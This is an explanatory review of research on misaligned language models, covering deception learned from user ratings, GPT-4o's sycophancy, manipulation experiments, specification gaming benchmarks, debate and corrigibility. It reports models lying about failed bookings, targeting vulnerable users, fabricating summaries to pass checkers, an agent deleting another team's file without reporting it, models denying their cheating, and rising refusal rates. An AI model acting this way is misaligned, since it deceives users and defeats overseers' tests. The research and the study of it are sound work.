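| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

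Before training, the model behaved well except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

The booking assistant is much like the invented hotel assistant from the discussion of deception. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This was deception under the 2021 definition because the statement was false, the user's approval would have made sense if it were true, and the approval earned the reward. The model also learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Such a question contains no lie, but a user who gives up on the trip may never hear about the error.

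In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried making only some of the users vulnerable. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from details in their background, such as a hint that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the exact cue did not matter. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model scored the same as before training.

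When the researchers let a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and quite often planned to deceive the user for that purpose. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers. Still, someone looking only for malice would have found very little, which is one reason to define manipulation without reference to intent.

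#### Separate judges

Williams and colleagues also tested something like the separate evaluator. Before training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered out conversations it classified as harmful. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the trained model from lying, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

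This does not directly test what Kenton and colleagues proposed, because the judge could only veto conversations and the ratings still came from the users. A human evaluator who could see the booking tool's error message would also have caught the lie easily. Williams and colleagues also note that the model usually has no information about outside raters, so it cannot exploit one person's weaknesses. It can still learn what works on raters in general. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead outside raters on factual and coding questions. A separate evaluator therefore makes tampering harder but does not remove the incentive for it.

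#### What simulated users can show

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies in certain situations. Their experiment shows that training can find and exploit such a weakness, but not how many real people have it. They call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Conversations in the four settings lasted only one or two turns, and in exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The problem is not limited to Llama, however, since it also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

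### GPT-4o and real users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues had simulated this kind of feedback, but these ratings came from real users. The comparison is imperfect because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data,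 so the ratings may not have been the only cause. It is also debatable whether the sycophancy amounts to manipulation. The 2021 paper includes flattery on its list, but it is hard to say whether the model bypassed people's judgment or merely pleased them.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were the closest the process had to separate evaluators, but OpenAI released the update despite their doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

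### Experiments with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures how far a model can change what people believe and do. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Laura Weidinger co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About two-thirds of them then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read one-sided flip cards.

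The table covers people who started neutral or leaning towards the promoted side. It shows the share who moved at least half of the remaining distance to that side's extreme. The shares are calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a hidden goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |

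The model had by far its largest effect in finance, where it also made people more willing to stake a bonus payment on their chosen investment. After talking to it, 62% and 60% did so, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In health, it was no better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and significantly worse when it had only a hidden goal.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was given only a goal, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because the model used them when people were already resisting. The study had no group that talked to a model arguing openly for one side, so it cannot separate the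 effect of manipulation from that of an engaging conversation.

The 8.8% is the more interesting figure for the 2021 paper's argument because nobody had asked for those tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated people, in which the rate was 22.3% when the model had only a hidden goal and 1.9% when its task was to help the person decide. A goal that competes with helping someone can therefore be enough to bring out manipulative tactics. But the researchers supplied that goal in a prompt, so they did not test whether training would produce one. In Google DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) presents the work mainly as research on misuse, which the 2021 paper had excluded. King also cautions that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

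Advice given openly can have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study of 572 people, neither a chatbot nor a human adviser changed how participants chose to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when influence stops being covert. The 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them saw warnings that named the model's tactics and explained its possible aim. On average, their beliefs moved 78% less towards the hidden aim than those of people who saw no warnings. This fits Carroll and colleagues' emphasis on covertness, although the warnings may also have made people distrust the chatbot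 in general.

The warnings were accurate because, before each reply, the model recorded which tactic it planned to use. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated classifier scored just 0.01 to 0.11 when compared with their labels. Google DeepMind's automated judge also did worse on difficult examples, with 57% accuracy compared with 95% on clear ones. The separate human evaluator that Kenton and colleagues suggested would face the same difficulty, since even people outside the conversation often disagree about which replies are manipulative.

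## Gamed objectives, harmful content and the proposed remedies

Manipulating a rater is one way for a system to earn reward without doing its job. Kenton and colleagues call the wider problem objective gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in its stated objective to score well without doing what the designer wanted. They connect it to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam results become a worse guide to how well a school teaches once funding depends on them and teachers drop everything the exam leaves out.

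### A summarizer and a negotiator

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, so developers often learn the reward from people. They show raters two summaries of the same text, ask which is better, and train a reward model r to predict the answer. A common method is to minimize

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other. The developers then train the summarizer to write text that scores highly.

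In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI optimized summaries against a reward model. The summaries improved at first, but with further optimization, human ratings fell while the reward model's score stayed high.

Random errors in the reward model would not explain that fall. Suppose a score is the summary's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A summary that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, but a higher score still means a better summary. For quality to fall, the error has to grow faster than the score. This can happen because the raters compared fairly ordinary summaries, so the reward model never learned to score the strange ones that hard optimization produces. Stiennon and colleagues limited the problem by penalizing the summarizer for drifting too far from the model they had started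 with.

The paper's other example has no learned reward. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain with each other over a set of objects. The reward depended on the deal, not on whether people could follow the conversation, and the agents drifted into a language that worked between them but that people could not understand. Once someone notices an omission like this, it is easier to fix than a faulty reward model.

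In 2021, most known cases of objective gaming involved delegate agents, such as a boat in a video game that went in circles collecting points. Kenton and colleagues wrote that researchers were only beginning to see it in language systems.

### Gaming by reasoning models

Specification gaming is now common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers and users did not intend. They tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two Claude models and Grok 4. In most of the settings, all of the models gamed the task at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least.

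In one setting, a model must summarize several articles and save the summaries, but one file is empty. The checking program, which the model can read, only tests whether each summary exists and is 200 to 500 characters long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and has one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by recording sales that break the rules, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In a third setting, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends a better email assistant, and the researchers measured how much more often the model hid it than a similar message about a different product.

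To find a cause, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code. The second model gamed its objective more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

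The models received no reward in these tests, so they had learned the habit in training. It is unclear from the study whether training had rewarded similar tricks or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Letting models reason for longer made them game slightly more on average, though every model gamed less in at least one setting.

Some of this behaviour might come from models following badly written instructions. The coding settings ask for a program that matches a specification and passes all the tests, but one test is wrong, so no program can do both. The sales agent's instructions make the quota its top priority and tell it only to "avoid" large discounts. When the researchers explicitly ruled out the improper sales, gaming in that setting fell almost to zero. They acknowledge that their tasks may contain ambiguities, but point out that in most settings at least one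 model rarely gamed, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour. An ambiguous instruction is also a designer's mistake, which is the kind of problem the 2021 paper was concerned with.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

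The table shows eight of the models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
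| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra is one of the most capable models available, so a model can be highly capable without cheating often. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that the rate depends on how a developer builds each model, not only on which company the developer is. The models differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which choices matter. But a developer whose model cheats in half of its runs can no longer plausibly say that nobody knows how to make models cheat less.

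A low cheating rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Security researchers at Dreadnode found similar behaviour in 22 models, described by Kouremetis (2026) in *Every Model Cheats*. The models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They looked up published solutions or read the answers from the testing system's own files. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. The 8.5% is more worrying than the 33.0%, because looking up a solution is a mild offence if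 nobody has forbidden it.

AI agents also cheat more when they see a teammate get away with it. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents worked on problems with access to a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Gray Swan's results are good evidence that developers can avoid most gaming on ordinary tasks, but a rate near 1% there does not guarantee the same rate in a team of agents.

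### Harmful content

In 2020, doctors working with the health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. A simulated patient asked whether to kill themselves, and GPT-3 answered that it thought they should.

Harmful content includes discriminatory language, dangerous instructions and bad advice to people in distress. Kenton and colleagues count it as accidental misalignment because nobody, including the designers, intended it, and they trace much of it to the web text that models learn from. Some bias is visible only across many outputs, as when a model nearly always makes doctors men, even though any single sentence with a male doctor is harmless.

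Training after the initial stage of learning from text can change how models respond to people in distress. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared two experimental OpenAI models. One received ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the researchers replaced 5% of the training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The second model did better on two mental-health evaluations, scoring 0.479 against 0.385 on one and 0.519 against 0.463 on the other. A version trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health and mental-health evaluations, so the improvement did not come only from learning the right answers to medical questions.

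On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, the score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000. But the refusal rate on that test also rose, from 7% to 40%, and refusing to engage with a lonely or desperate person may not be kind. These scores compare two training runs and do not measure how often a public chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI agents argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, proposed this with two colleagues in 2018. The judge may not be able to work out the answer alone, but each agent has a reason to point out the other's lies. The hope is that at every Nash equilibrium, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

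The theoretical case uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. If the judge can do only a limited (polynomial-time) calculation, rewarding a single agent for answers that pass the judge's check can solve problems in NP, such as a large sudoku, where a solution is quick to check even if it is hard to find. Debate can solve problems in PSPACE, the larger class of problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. A typical example asks whether White can force a win in a chess-like game with a limited number of moves:

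there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that, for every reply, … White wins.

A full proof that White has a forced win would need an answer to every possible defence, which is far too much to read. In a debate, one agent plays White and the other Black, and the judge only has to check how that one game ends. If White has a forced win, the agent playing White can always demonstrate it by winning.

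This argument assumes perfect play, which no trained model achieves, and a judge who checks the last step correctly. Kenton and colleagues also worried that debate rewards agents for convincing the judge, when a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth. The extra power that PSPACE implies could make a debater better at deception than an agent trained without debate. They still thought it was probably better to have agents that can debate, because they hoped that people would mostly find true arguments more convincing. They suggested giving debaters a way to look up and cite evidence.

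A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument so long that finding it is impractical, which makes the argument harder to refute than to make. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2025 with a new form of debate in which, under certain stability assumptions, the honest side needs only about as much computation as its opponent.

Experiments support the hope when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. With a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, the opposite of what Kenton and his co-authors had feared. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine,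 which makes lying about a story difficult.

A broader test that Kenton led that same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate beat an alternative in which a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but the results on other tasks were mixed. Debate seems to help largely by giving the judge missing facts, while the original proposal was meant to help with arguments too difficult for the judge to assess unaided. AI judges are also an imperfect substitute for people, who may fall for different tricks.

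### Updating the reward model

Another remedy is to keep correcting the reward model while the system trains. When the summarizer starts producing strange text that scores too highly, people rate some of that text. The developers then retrain the reward model on the new ratings, so such text no longer gets a high score.

Choosing how often to update the reward model is difficult. If updates are rare, the system has time to exploit each version. Frequent updates require people to supply ratings continuously, and the system has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Developers have to balance how fast the system and the reward model learn. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected ratings in large batches, which was more practical but corrected errors more slowly.

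Updating the reward model helps when it has learned badly from its data or has seen too narrow a range of examples. Kenton and colleagues name a third cause of error, where the system has fooled the person giving the ratings. New ratings from that person only repeat the mistake. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot received new ratings in every round of training, and its harmful behaviour grew more extreme.

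Developers who reward reasoning models for passing automatic tests face a similar problem. They fix the tests as they discover exploits, but this leaves any undiscovered exploits in place.

### Expecting the designer to be wrong

The 2021 paper closes by suggesting that designers should make their systems account for likely mistakes in the design. The idea builds on work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent is uncertain about its true objective and treats what people do and say as evidence about it. The stated reward is then evidence of what the designer wanted, mainly in the situations the designer had in mind.

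An example shows why such an agent would accept correction. A hotel assistant is considering whether to offer an unhappy guest a free night. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to the hotel and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

- Make the offer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask the manager, who approves only a good offer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

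In general, if U is the unknown value of acting, then E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so asking is never worse than acting without asking or not acting. This assumes that the manager knows the hotel's goals and that asking has no downside. An agent that is certain of U expects no benefit from asking, even when it is wrong.

This is hard to turn into a training method. The designer has to specify which objectives the agent should consider possible, and may leave out the right one. A reward of one point per booking also gives the hotel assistant no incentive to treat bookings as an uncertain measure of what the hotel wants.

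Jagadeesh and colleagues put something close to this suggestion into practice, though without an explicit calculation of this kind. They reward traits including corrigibility, which covers finding out what the user intends, accepting correction or shutdown, and not resisting changes to its goals. On conversations not used in training, the model's corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468. When the researchers trained on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, a sample of ten other alignment and health evaluations showed no significant improvement, so the reward mattered and not just the subject matter. One drawback was some extra caution, as refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

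The effect on gaming is less clear. A version trained on beneficial behaviour in health conversations alone improved from 0.136 to 0.400 on a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating. But in a separate analysis of the main model on such tasks, the rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (47.3% compared with 49.7%).

A designer can also tell a model that something may be wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in the three settings where the task was impossible to do honestly. When they told models to skip any article that was impossible to summarize, made-up summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. In the two settings with a faulty test, they told models not to write code just to satisfy particular tests and to report any incorrect test. These instructions reduced gaming much less, even though they described the designer's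 mistake almost exactly.
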